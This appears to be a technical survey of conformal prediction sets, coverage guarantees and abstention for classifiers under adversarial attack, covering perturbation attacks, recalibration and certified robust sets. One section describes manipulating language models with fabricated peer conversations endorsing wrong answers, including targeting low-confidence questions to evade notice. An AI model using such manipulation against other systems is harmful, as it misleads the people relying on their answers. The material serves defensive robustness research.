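# Prediction Sets and Abstention for Classifiers under Adversarial Inputs

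## Prediction sets, coverage and abstention on ordinary inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers compute a probability for every label and report the most probable one. Ordinary training does not guarantee that these probabilities are accurate, and a classifier can give a wrong label a probability of 0.99.

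A classifier can return a set of labels, called a prediction set, instead of a single label. The set might contain one animal for a clear photograph and four for a blurred one. Its coverage is the probability that it contains the true label. The user chooses a target coverage of 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means 90%. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that reach this target with any classifier, however inaccurate, and for any distribution of the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others in the late 1990s, and traces its most practical version, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

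The size of a prediction set can also determine whether a classifier answers or abstains. If the set for a photograph holds six labels, no single label deserves much trust, and the program can abstain and pass the photograph to a person.

The coverage guarantee depends on new inputs resembling the data that the user set aside for calibration. An adversary who alters or chooses inputs violates this assumption. Understanding how that weakens the guarantee requires knowing how it works without an adversary.

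### From probabilities to a set

Split conformal prediction starts with a trained classifier and calibration data, which are n labelled examples not used in training. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a score s(x, y), a number for how badly the label y fits the input x. A high score means a poor fit. The simplest choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to y.
2. For each calibration example, compute the score of its true label.
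3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. This value is the threshold τ.
4. For a new input x, return every label y whose score s(x, y) is at most τ.

The calibration examples have to be fresh because a classifier usually fits its training examples better than new ones. Scores from the training data would be too low, and so would the threshold. The n + 1 in the third step corrects for the finite sample. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the formula sets the threshold at the 901st smallest score. The 900th would give a coverage of only 900/1,001 when no two scores are equal, slightly below the 90% target. At the same α, with fewer than nine calibration examples, k would exceed n, and τ is then infinite by convention. Every set then contains every label, so the sets are valid but uninformative.

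For example, a classifier might have ten labels, 999 calibration images and α = 0.1. Then k is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so τ is the 900th smallest calibration score, which might be 0.8. The simple score is one minus the label's probability, so the prediction set includes every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.2. For a new photograph, the classifier gives 0.55 to "cat", 0.25 to "dog" and 0.12 to "deer", and splits the remaining 0.08 among the other seven labels. The first three labels score 0.45, 0.75 and 0.88, so the prediction set contains only "cat" and "dog".

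### Why the true label lands in the set

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new input's true label. In practice Sₙ₊₁ is unknown because the true label is unknown, but the proof uses only its rank. For now, we assume that no two scores are equal.

The set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ τ. Since τ is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If Sₙ₊₁ lies below τ, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is k or better. If it lies above τ, at least k scores lie below it, so its rank is worse than k. The argument so far uses only the order of the scores.

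Random examples are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Suppose that the n calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable. The classifier learned from other data, so the score is a fixed function that treats all n + 1 examples alike, and the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. Sₙ₊₁ is therefore equally likely to have each rank from 1 to n + 1. This is the only step in the proof that uses exchangeability. The probability that the rank is at most k is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. In the example, it is 900/1,000, or exactly 90%.

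The lower bound holds even when scores are tied. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so it stays close to the target when n is large.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If someone shuffles a finite pool of photographs and draws 999 for calibration and one for testing, the draws depend on each other because no photograph can come up twice, but they are exchangeable and the proof still holds. If someone then alters the pixels of a test photograph of a cat until the classifier gives "cat" a low probability, the true label's score may take rank 1,000 every time. The threshold is unchanged, but the rank is no longer uniform, so 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed. Experiments confirm that coverage falls.

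Coverage does not depend on the classifier's accuracy, but a poor classifier produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, consider scores that are random noise. Coverage still holds, because the sets become random selections of labels that are large enough to include the true one at the required rate. In the ten-class example, each label would be included with probability 0.9, for an average of nine labels per set.

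### Two scores

Any fixed function can serve as the score, so the choice is about which inputs get large sets. Two scores dominate the work on classification, and Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, write both in compact form. With p(y) for the probability that the classifier gives to label y on input x, the first is the one already used:

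s(x, y) = 1 − p(y).

The second comes from Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, and its sets go by the name of adaptive prediction sets. It adds up probabilities from the top of the ranking down to the label in question:

s(x, y) = (sum of p(y′) over all labels y′ with p(y′) > p(y)) + u · p(y),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh each time. The random factor breaks ties, so that coverage can meet the target exactly. Practitioners often drop it and count p(y) in full, which amounts to u = 1. On the photograph above the scores are then 0.55 for "cat", 0.80 for "dog" and 0.92 for "deer". This score needs its own calibration, and its threshold has nothing to do with 0.8. If the threshold were 0.93, three labels would enter.

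The two scores can give very different prediction sets on hard inputs. Suppose a photograph is so murky that all ten probabilities are close to 0.1. Under the first score, every label scores about 0.9, above the threshold of 0.8, so the prediction set is empty and certain to miss the true label. A large set would better reflect the classifier's uncertainty. Under the cumulative score with a threshold of 0.93, the set contains nine labels. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the first score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. Coverage over all inputs can still average 90%.

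The cumulative score was designed to spread coverage more evenly across inputs. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) recalls that if the classifier's probabilities were the true ones, this score would produce the smallest sets with the target coverage at each input. Real classifiers do not have the true probabilities, so the score tends to make coverage more even but does not guarantee even coverage.

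### What 90% coverage leaves open

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over random inputs and random calibration data. Each of these averages can hide something.

Coverage is an average over inputs, so prediction sets can reach their target coverage while failing for an entire group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the true label for people in A and never for people in B, coverage is still 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a doctor who tells each patient what range of effects to expect from a drug. Her statements can be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25.

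If the groups can be named in advance, one remedy is to calibrate separately within each group, so that each has its own threshold. The same works for labels, where each candidate label has a threshold computed from calibration examples of its own class. Each threshold is then based on less data. The 999 images in the example, spread over ten classes, leave about 100 per class.

How much that matters depends on the second average, which is over calibration data. With one fixed calibration set, coverage approaches some number near 90% as the number of new test inputs grows, and a different calibration set gives a different number. For independent examples without ties, this number follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). In the example these are 900 and 100, which gives a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of just under 0.01, so a user may get 88% coverage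 with an unlucky calibration set or 92% with a lucky one. With 99 calibration images the standard deviation is about 0.03, and coverage of 84% would not be very surprising.

A user who wants 90% coverage from their particular calibration set, not just on average over possible calibration sets, can use a stricter threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that lowering α by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) achieves the original target coverage with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data. For n = 999 and δ = 0.05, the reduction is about 0.039, so the threshold becomes the 939th smallest score instead of the 900th. Vovk calls the inequality somewhat crude, and an exact calculation gives a smaller reduction. This guarantee requires independent examples, whereas exchangeability is enough for average coverage.

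Ideally, prediction sets would have conditional coverage, meaning that they contain the true label with probability at least 90% at every input. Vovk proved that no classification method can guarantee this in a useful form without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at every input under every possible distribution, and inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has positive probability. Then at almost every input, the set includes each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. Its expected size is therefore at least (1 − α) times the number of labels, or nine labels when there are ten classes and α = 0.1.

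To see why, suppose a photograph shows a cat, and the distribution is altered so that every input in a tiny region around that photograph is a ship. If the region is small enough, the training and calibration data will almost never contain an example from it, so the method will behave as before. But the guarantee also applies to the altered distribution, where the photograph's prediction set must contain "ship" with probability at least 1 − α. The set must therefore contain "ship" with that probability under the original distribution too. The same argument applies to every other label.

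Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that coverage hold within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. An ordinary method meets this requirement trivially if it is run at a miscoverage rate of αδ instead of α. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that means using sets with 99.5% coverage instead of 95%. For numerical predictions, they proved that no method can give intervals that are essentially shorter on average than those from this approach. Guarantees for a limited collection of groups are still possible.

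This gap matters more for security than for ordinary statistics because a marginal guarantee weights inputs by how often they occur naturally, while an adversary can choose which inputs to submit. If coverage is zero on a tenth of natural inputs, the adversary can submit only those, without altering any pixels.

### Accepting, abstaining and two ways to count errors

Many applications need a single label or none, rather than a prediction set. A separate literature on selective classification covers classifiers that may decline to answer. Acceptance means returning a single label, and abstention means declining to return one. A simple rule based on prediction sets is to accept when the set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise. Under this rule, the classifier abstains on the photograph whose set contains "cat" and "dog". Another rule ignores the set and accepts when the highest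 probability exceeds a threshold.

Here, *coverage* has its conformal meaning, the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. Selective classification uses the same word for the share of inputs that the classifier accepts, which is how *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines it. We call that share the *acceptance rate*.

Errors among accepted inputs allow two counts. The accepted-error rate is the share of *all* inputs that the classifier both accepts and labels wrongly. Selective risk is the share of *accepted* inputs that it labels wrongly, so

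selective risk = accepted-error rate / acceptance rate.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 photographs, accepts 600 and gets 30 of those wrong. Its accepted-error rate is 3% (30 of 1,000) and its selective risk is 5% (30 of 600). If another rule accepts only 100 photographs and gets 10 of them wrong, the accepted-error rate falls to 1% but the selective risk doubles to 10%. Someone who runs the whole system and pays for each mistake may care about the accepted-error rate. A patient who has just received a diagnosis cares about the selective risk, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes as the risk of a "silent" failure, meaning a wrong answer that was not flagged as doubtful.

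Neither number is the same as α. At 90% coverage, prediction sets can miss the true label on 10% of all inputs, and some or all of those misses may be sets that contain a single wrong label.

### Four adversaries

Which part of the guarantee might still hold depends on how much control the adversary has over the input. Four cases recur in the literature, and a result for one seldom applies to another.

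The most studied adversary replaces an ordinary photograph x with some x̃ at a distance of at most r, for instance in Euclidean distance over the pixel values, while the true label stays the same. All the points within reach form the perturbation ball. A defence aims for robust coverage, which means coverage of at least 1 − α whichever point of the ball the adversary chooses. Yan and colleagues state their guarantee in this form. Because it holds for every point of the ball, it holds even against an adversary who has the network's weights and knows τ. Such an adversary may want to push the true label out of the prediction set, or to enlarge the set until the classifier abstains, which is harmful when each abstention takes up a person's time.

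Another kind of adversary changes the mixture from which inputs are drawn, rather than tailoring single inputs to the classifier. The mixture can also change without an adversary. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a diagnostic model whose calibration scans came half from infants and half from adults, while infants make up 5% of those in the clinic. New examples are still random draws, but from a different distribution than the calibration data. How much of the coverage guarantee can be kept depends on how far apart the two distributions are and how much is known about the difference.

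Some systems receive inputs in a stream and receive the true label after each prediction. In this setting, the adversary may choose the whole sequence of inputs and labels, and may adapt it to the sets the classifier has returned so far. Because no distribution is assumed, a guarantee on the probability of coverage at the next step makes little sense. We can still require that, over a long stretch, the share of sets containing the true label be close to 1 − α.

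The last adversary can submit any input. It need not be within a given radius of a clean photograph, and it may be random static or an object from none of the ten classes. In those cases no label is correct, so every prediction set misses and coverage is no longer a meaningful target. The classifier should abstain, but a threshold set using 999 ordinary photographs does not bound how often it will fail to do so.

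## How an attack breaks coverage, and what recalibration repairs

The proof of coverage uses exchangeability in only one step, and an attack invalidates that step. Altering the input changes the true label's score to a new value S̃, while the calibration scores still come from unaltered examples.

The rest of the proof still holds. The set contains the true label exactly when S̃ ≤ τ, so coverage under attack is the share of attacked inputs whose true label scores at most τ. Clean calibration data do not determine this share. At a threshold of 0.8, an attack that raises the score of the true label "cat" from 0.45 to 0.75 leaves the label in the set, while one that raises it to 0.85 removes it. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) expresses the loss of coverage as the share of inputs whose true label the attack moves above τ, minus the share whose true label it moves below.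 The second share can be greater than zero because an attack sometimes lowers the true label's score on an input that the classifier had misjudged.

### Two aims of an attack

A coverage attack tries to raise the true label's score above τ. A set-size attack tries to bring the scores of as many labels as possible to τ or below. In the photograph example, "cat" has a probability of 0.55 and "dog" has 0.25, and the threshold of 0.8 admits every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If an attacker shifts the probabilities to 0.15 for "cat" and 0.75 for "dog", the set contains only "dog". If the attacker instead gives five labels 0.2 each, the set contains all five.

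The coverage attack harms people who act on the answer. A system that accepts only single-label sets would have abstained on the original photograph, but it accepts the altered one and returns "dog". The set-size attack instead harms people who need a short list, and someone who monitors only coverage will not notice it because the true label can stay in the set.

The type of harm depends on the threshold as well as the attack. The classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.15 on the altered photograph. A threshold of 0.8 excludes "cat" because it admits only labels with a probability of at least 0.2. A threshold of 0.9 lowers that cutoff to 0.1, so the set contains both "dog" and "cat". Raising the threshold therefore recovers coverage but makes the prediction sets larger.

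### Measured losses with clean calibration

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, measured the loss of coverage on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They calibrated an image classifier on clean photographs for 90% coverage. It reached the target on clean test photographs, but coverage fell to about 30% on attacked ones, roughly what three labels drawn at random from the ten would achieve. This result motivated their method, which combines conformal prediction with randomized smoothing.

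The attacks were not especially strong. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) write in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* that early work on robust conformal prediction allowed changes of about 0.125 in Euclidean distance on this dataset, whereas research on adversarial defences commonly allows 0.5.

An attacker can also break coverage without changing the question. Hu and Su tested language models on multiple-choice questions with four options, scoring each answer as one minus its probability. They calibrated on the probabilities each model gave when answering alone, then showed it the same questions with a fabricated conversation in which other models appear to state their answers.

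Across four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when all the peers endorsed the same wrong answer. It rose to about 94% when the peers gave mixed answers or all endorsed the correct one. In one of the three runs, the peers' wrong answer removed the correct answer from the prediction set on 19.8% of items and added it on 3.2%, a net coverage loss of 16.6 percentage points.

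An attacker who chooses which questions to attack can do more damage while attracting less attention. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into one pooled predictor and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it was least confident. An attacker can identify these questions without knowing the correct answers. Coverage on them fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while coverage over all questions fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. Attacking a random 10% lowered coverage on the attacked questions by only 14.3 points.

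A rule that accepts single-answer sets and escalates the rest would still accept some of these failures. Of the questions where peer pressure changed the pooled predictor's top answer from right to wrong, 12.1% had a prediction set containing only the wrong answer. This estimate is rough because a typical test split had about 64 such questions. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, the rate was 71.4%.

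Three of the four models missed the coverage target under pressure even when each had its own threshold, because each threshold still came from answers given without peers. Coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen-7B, 72% for Llama-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-9B. When all four models shared one threshold, Llama-8B appeared immune, with 99.3% coverage under pressure. The other three models give the correct answer a probability below 0.001 on 12% to 21% of questions even when they answer alone, so the shared threshold had to admit any answer with a probability of at least 0.0004.

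At a target of 95%, separate calibration helped much more. It raised coverage to about 90% for Qwen-7B and about 88% for Mistral-7B, so much of the loss at that level came from sharing a threshold. The cumulative score appeared to resist the attack because its sets contained nearly all four options, which left little chance of excluding the correct one.

Hu and Su also considered a standard correction for changes in the mixture of inputs, which gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the test inputs. The correction has no effect here because the questions are the same in calibration and testing. Counting the conversation as part of the input does not help either, because the attacker can rewrite the conversation after the defender has estimated the weights.

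The models are small by 2026 standards, and Hu and Su inserted the conversations themselves instead of compromising a working multi-model system. The effect also varied widely between models. Gemma-9B and Qwen-7B were about equally confident when answering alone, but peers that gave wrong answers lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.15 for Gemma-9B and 0.75 for Qwen-7B.

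### Attacks that enlarge the set

Liu and colleagues tested three conformal methods on ordinary image classifiers under stronger attacks. In two of the tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, a common limit in this field. Coverage was good, but the sets contained almost all of the 10 labels in CIFAR-10 and almost all of the 100 in the harder CIFAR-100. On clean photographs, the sets averaged 1.03 and 2.39 labels, respectively.

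Prediction sets become more useful when the classifier resists attack. Developers usually achieve this through adversarial training, in which they attack the training examples and teach the classifier to label them correctly. Under a strong combination of attacks, Liu and colleagues found that these classifiers produced sets averaging 2.54 labels on CIFAR-10, with 93% coverage, and 14.29 labels on CIFAR-100, with 92% coverage. The classifiers' top answers were right on only 48% and 25% of the attacked photographs, respectively, so the sets often contained the correct label when the top answer was wrong.

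A classifier can be more accurate under attack and still produce larger sets. Liu and colleagues compared basic adversarial training with two refinements, TRADES and MART, and concluded that the refinements often enlarge the sets. Their measurements clearly support this for MART, which gave higher accuracy under attack and larger sets on all four datasets, but TRADES gave larger sets on only one. The researchers attribute large sets partly to probabilities spread over many labels, and they reduced set sizes by penalizing this spread during training.

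*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPSA (optimal size attack), which aims to enlarge the prediction set. An attacker who does not know α or τ cannot count how many labels fall under the threshold, so OPSA maximises a smooth count of the labels that fit better than the true one. Any set that contains the true label also contains every label that fits better. If the attack pushes the true label to sixth place, every set that covers it has at least six labels.

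The same change often raises the true label's score, so OPSA would probably reduce coverage if the threshold came from clean data. Bao and colleagues attacked both the calibration and test images, and coverage stayed close to 90% throughout, but the attack made the sets larger. The table gives the average set sizes they reported on CIFAR-10 for classifiers with different adversarial training. FGSM is an attack that alters the image in one step, and PGD is a stronger one that takes many steps.

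| Training method | Clean photographs | PGD, 40 steps | OPSA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Against FGSM | 2.00 | 7.07 | 7.29 |
| Against PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| Against OPSA | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 |

OPSA produced larger sets than PGD for the first four classifiers, but by at most 0.22 labels. An attack aimed only at misclassification already causes most of the increase in set size, because it also pushes the true label down the ranking.

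The last row of the table shows the corresponding defence, in which Bao and colleagues split each batch of training examples in two. They use one part to set a threshold, as in ordinary calibration, and apply the OPSA attack to the other. They train the classifier to keep the true label of each attacked example in the prediction set while keeping the set small. On CIFAR-10, this defence gave the smallest sets under both attacks.

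The advantage nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100. Under OPSA, the new training gave sets averaging 32.07 labels, and TRADES gave 32.30. Under a ten-step PGD attack, TRADES gave smaller sets, with 32.05 labels against 33.85. Small batches may be part of the reason. Bao and colleagues recommend five to ten examples per class when setting the threshold during training, which means 500 to 1,000 for CIFAR-100, but their hardware limited them to batches of 200.

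### Calibrating on attacked examples

The defender can respond to an attack by applying it to the calibration data as well and recomputing the threshold, which usually rises. If the attack uses the same procedure on every example, the n attacked calibration scores and the attacked test score are exchangeable again, so the original proof still guarantees the target coverage. This works even for attacks that use the true label, because the defender knows the true labels of the calibration examples.

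Hu and Su tested recalibration under peer pressure. Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored the pooled predictor's coverage to 90.0%. It lowered the minimum probability for including an answer from 0.103 to 0.009, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. With clean calibration, pressure had already reduced the share of questions with a single-answer set, which the system can answer alone, from 44.6% to 9.2%. Recalibration reduced it further, to 3.6%.

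A defender may know the kind of attack but not its strength. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied how coverage changes when the calibration and test attacks differ in strength. A stronger calibration attack gives higher calibration scores, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. For any fixed test attack, coverage therefore rises or stays the same as the calibration attack gets stronger. If the test attack is weaker than the calibration attack, coverage exceeds the target and the sets are larger than necessary, but if it is stronger, coverage falls below the target.

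Exact coverage at an unknown strength is out of reach, so Qian and Xing allow a tolerance β on either side of the target. For small attacks, they derive a range of test strengths over which coverage stays within the tolerance. The length of this range is

β / (G · g),

where G measures how fast the classifier's probabilities change as the input moves, and g is the density of calibration examples at the threshold. The range is long when the classifier reacts slowly to changes and few examples lie close to the threshold. The strength of the calibration attack does not appear in the formula. A stronger one moves the range towards stronger test attacks but does not lengthen it.

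The experiments only partly match the theory. Qian and Xing tested image classifiers on four datasets with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage rose with the strength of the calibration attack, as predicted. But the range of test strengths that kept coverage within two percentage points of the target widened when they raised the calibration strength from 8/255 to 16/255. This may be because the formula treats G and g as constants. Once an attack has driven a probability close to zero, there is little left to reduce, so extra strength has less effect than the formula implies.

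### Choosing a defence against a known list of attacks

A defender who expects one of several attacks can calibrate against all of them. Luo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, treat this as a game in which the attacker picks an attack from a known list and the defender picks a classifier from a collection. An earlier version of the work, by Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, sets out the procedure:

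1. For each classifier, apply every listed attack to the calibration data, compute a threshold for each attack, and keep the highest.
2. On separate labelled data, measure the average set size for every pairing of a classifier with an attack.
3. Find the probabilities with which to use each classifier so that the average set size under the worst listed attack is as small as possible.

The first step ensures coverage of at least 1 − α under any listed attack, because the chosen threshold is at least as high as the one calibrated for that attack. The other two steps concern only set size.

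Suppose classifier A's prediction sets average 3 labels under the first attack and 5 under the second, while classifier B's average 6 and 2. In the worst case, a defender who always uses A gets sets averaging 5 labels, and one who always uses B gets sets averaging 6. Using A two-thirds of the time and B one-third gives an average of 4 under either attack. This works only if the attacker cannot find out which classifier the defender will use on a given input. In the 2024 experiments on medical images, the best strategy was often to use a single robust classifier, which does not require hiding the choice.

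The coverage theorem in the 2024 version assumes that the attacker applies the same attack from the list to every input. An attacker who chooses a different attack for each input can reduce coverage further. Suppose there are two attacks, and at the chosen threshold each removes the true label from the prediction sets of a different 10% of inputs. Coverage is 90% under either attack alone, but an attacker who picks the more harmful one for each input reduces it to 80%.

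Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, close this gap. They run every listed attack on each calibration example, keep the version that gives the true label its lowest probability, and set the threshold from these worst-case scores. On a new input, the true label's score under any listed attack is at most its worst-case score, which is exchangeable with the worst-case scores from calibration. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α even if the attacker chooses from the list separately for each input.

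How much recalibration enlarges the prediction sets depends heavily on the classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlevaro and colleagues allowed attacks to change each pixel value by up to 4/255. When they calibrated on the worst of several attacks, the sets averaged 8.4 labels with a highly robust classifier, while every set contained all 1,000 labels with an ordinary one.

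Another of their comparisons looks too favourable. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, they report sets of 12.3 labels for their method and 35.9 for ordinary calibration. With the same classifier, score and calibration data, their threshold can never be lower than the ordinary one, so their sets cannot be smaller on the same inputs. Something other than the calibration method must differ between the two figures.

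### When the real attack is not on the list

All these proofs compare the test score with scores from attacks the defender has already run. If the real attack is new, nothing limits how far it can raise the true label's score relative to those scores, and the coverage guarantee no longer applies. Luo and colleagues restrict their guarantee to the defined attack space, and Carlevaro and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot defend in advance against an unknown attack.

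The choice of attacks used for calibration can greatly change the size of the prediction sets. For the ordinary ImageNet classifier, Carlevaro and colleagues also calibrated against each attack separately. The average set had 39 labels with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, 499 with FGSM, and all 1,000 with PGD. Sets of all 1,000 labels require a threshold that admits practically everything, so the DeepFool threshold must have been lower. A defender who had calibrated only against DeepFool would therefore have fallen short of 90% coverage against PGD. It is unclear how far short, because Carlevaro and colleagues tested each threshold against the attacks used to calibrate it.

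This literature offers little direct evidence on unlisted attacks. Bao and colleagues used the same attack for calibration and testing, and Qian and Xing varied the attack's strength but not its type.

Even for a known attack, calibrating on a mixture of clean and attacked examples guarantees coverage only if the same share of test inputs is attacked, and the attacker controls that share. Suppose half the calibration examples are attacked, and the resulting threshold covers 99% of the clean ones and 81% of the attacked ones. Average coverage is 90%, but an attacker who alters every test input reduces it to 81%. Hu and Su suggest calibrating on a variety of synthetic peer conversations, but they have not tested this.

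Carlevaro and colleagues defend using a known list of attacks on practical grounds. A guarantee for every point in a perturbation ball also covers changes that no attacker could feasibly find, so they argue that no experiment could refute some of these claims. A defender can check a guarantee for listed attacks by running them. When someone discovers a new attack, the defender can add it to the list and recompute the threshold without retraining the classifier. This is a reasonable way to certify a product against specific threats, but it gives no protection against a new attack until the defender learns of it, and an attacker has good reason to keep it secret.

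To avoid relying on a list of attacks, the defender needs a limit on how much any permitted change can raise a score. Gendler and colleagues show how such a limit would bound the coverage of ordinary prediction sets. Suppose that no permitted change raises a score by more than 0.1. With a threshold of 0.8, the true label stays in the set whenever its clean score is at most 0.7. If 860 of the 999 calibration scores are at most 0.7, coverage is at least 860/1,000, or 86%, under every permitted attack, including those nobody has invented yet. However, such a limit is generally unknown for a modern neural network.

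## Coverage guaranteed for every small perturbation

A defender who knows how much any permitted perturbation can change a score can build prediction sets that keep their coverage guarantee under every attack inside the perturbation ball. These sets have to be larger for every input, because the defender cannot tell which inputs an adversary has altered.

### What robust coverage means

Let x be the clean input, y its true label, x̃ the input that the classifier receives, B(x) the perturbation ball around x, and C(x̃) the prediction set. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, define robust coverage as

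Pr[ C(x̃) contains y for every x̃ in B(x) ] ≥ 1 − α.

The randomness comes from drawing the calibration data and the clean example. The adversary acts after both draws. They may know the network's weights, the calibration data, the threshold, the clean input x and its true label, and they may perturb each input differently. They cannot choose x, move it outside the ball or tamper with the calibration data.

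The words "for every" must go inside the probability, so that with probability at least 90% the prediction set contains the true label under every allowed change to the input. If they were outside, the guarantee would cover only fixed changes applied to all inputs alike. An adversary who tailors the change to each input could still push coverage below 90%, just as one who picks from a list of attacks can. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) writes the condition with "for every" outside, but its proofs establish the stronger version. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) gets an equally strong guarantee by letting the altered input be any random variable that stays in the ball.

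The definition becomes vague when the score is random, as the cumulative score is with its random factor u, because whether the set contains y then depends on a number drawn after the adversary has acted. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) therefore requires the probability of covering y at the worst point of the ball, averaged over clean inputs, to be at least 1 − α. The paper's method adds random noise to each input, and an adversary who knows the noise in advance can break its coverage. This risk does not arise when the score involves no randomness.

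### Why an enlarged set is enough

The proof compares the set the classifier returns for x̃ with the ordinary set it would have returned for x. It has three premises.

1. The clean example is exchangeable with the calibration examples. Its ordinary prediction set therefore contains y with probability at least 1 − α.
2. The adversary stayed inside the ball. The clean input is therefore among the inputs from which someone could have reached x̃.
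3. For each label, the defender can compute a number that is no higher than the label's score at any of these possible originals.

Suppose the defender includes every label for which this number is at most τ. If the ordinary set at x contains the true label y, then s(x, y) ≤ τ. The clean input x is one of the possible originals, so the defender's number for y is at most s(x, y), and the enlarged set at x̃ also contains y. The ordinary set contains y with probability at least 1 − α, so the enlarged set does too, whichever x̃ the adversary chose.

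The same reasoning applies to every other label, so the enlarged set at x̃ contains the whole ordinary set at x. The argument doesn't require seeing x, and the altered input doesn't have to resemble the calibration data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states the same condition for its own guarantee, that only the unseen clean input must be exchangeable with the calibration data.

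The third premise requires the bound to be valid, but not exact. If the bound is too low, the set includes labels that no attack could have hidden, which makes the set larger but doesn't reduce coverage.

### Enlarging the set or raising the threshold

The construction above keeps calibration unchanged and adds computation at test time. It includes a label in the set if the label's lowest possible score in the ball is at most τ.

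In the ten-class example, τ is 0.8, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.2 to enter the set. If no permitted change moves any probability by more than 0.1, a label with a probability of 0.1 may have had 0.2 before an attack. The set therefore includes every label with a probability of at least 0.1. The photograph with 0.55 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.12 for "deer" now gets a set of three labels instead of two.

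The third label can keep the correct answer in the set during an attack. Suppose a clean photograph shows a dog, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.25. An attack that lowers this to 0.15 removes "dog" from the ordinary set but not from the enlarged one. The enlarged sets offer no protection against a change as large as the one in the earlier example, where the attack lowered "cat" by 0.4, from 0.55 to 0.15.

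The lower cutoff also makes abstention more common. To get a single-label set, a photograph now needs nine labels below 0.1 rather than 0.2. A photograph with 0.85 for "cat" and 0.11 for "dog" used to get a single label, but now the classifier abstains on it, even if nobody has altered it.

The other construction adds its extra computation during calibration. For each calibration example, the defender computes the highest score that the true label could reach anywhere in the ball, and sets the threshold from these worst-case scores. The defender then scores new inputs as usual. The proof is the one Carlevaro and colleagues use for a known list of attacks, except that the maximum is taken over the whole ball.

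If every score can rise by exactly 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the cutoff is again a probability of 0.1. In general, though, the two constructions give different sets. An attack may raise one label's score by more than the threshold has risen, so the set at x̃ may not contain the ordinary set at x. Coverage is still guaranteed on average.

The test-time construction also makes prediction slower, because it needs bounds for all ten labels of every new photograph. The calibration-time construction needs only one bound for each of the 999 calibration photographs, after which prediction is as fast as before. But it fixes the size of the ball in advance, while a defender who computes bounds at test time can use a larger ball for a suspicious input without recalibrating.

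Neither construction helps if the adversary can tamper with the calibration data. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, address this by finding the most cautious threshold consistent with at most k altered examples. In a simple version, if the adversary may have changed up to ten of the 999 calibration scores, the defender can use the 910th smallest score instead of the 900th. At least 900 of the 910 smallest scores are genuine, so the threshold is no lower than the one from clean data. Their optimization can give a lower threshold when the adversary can move each calibration input only a little.

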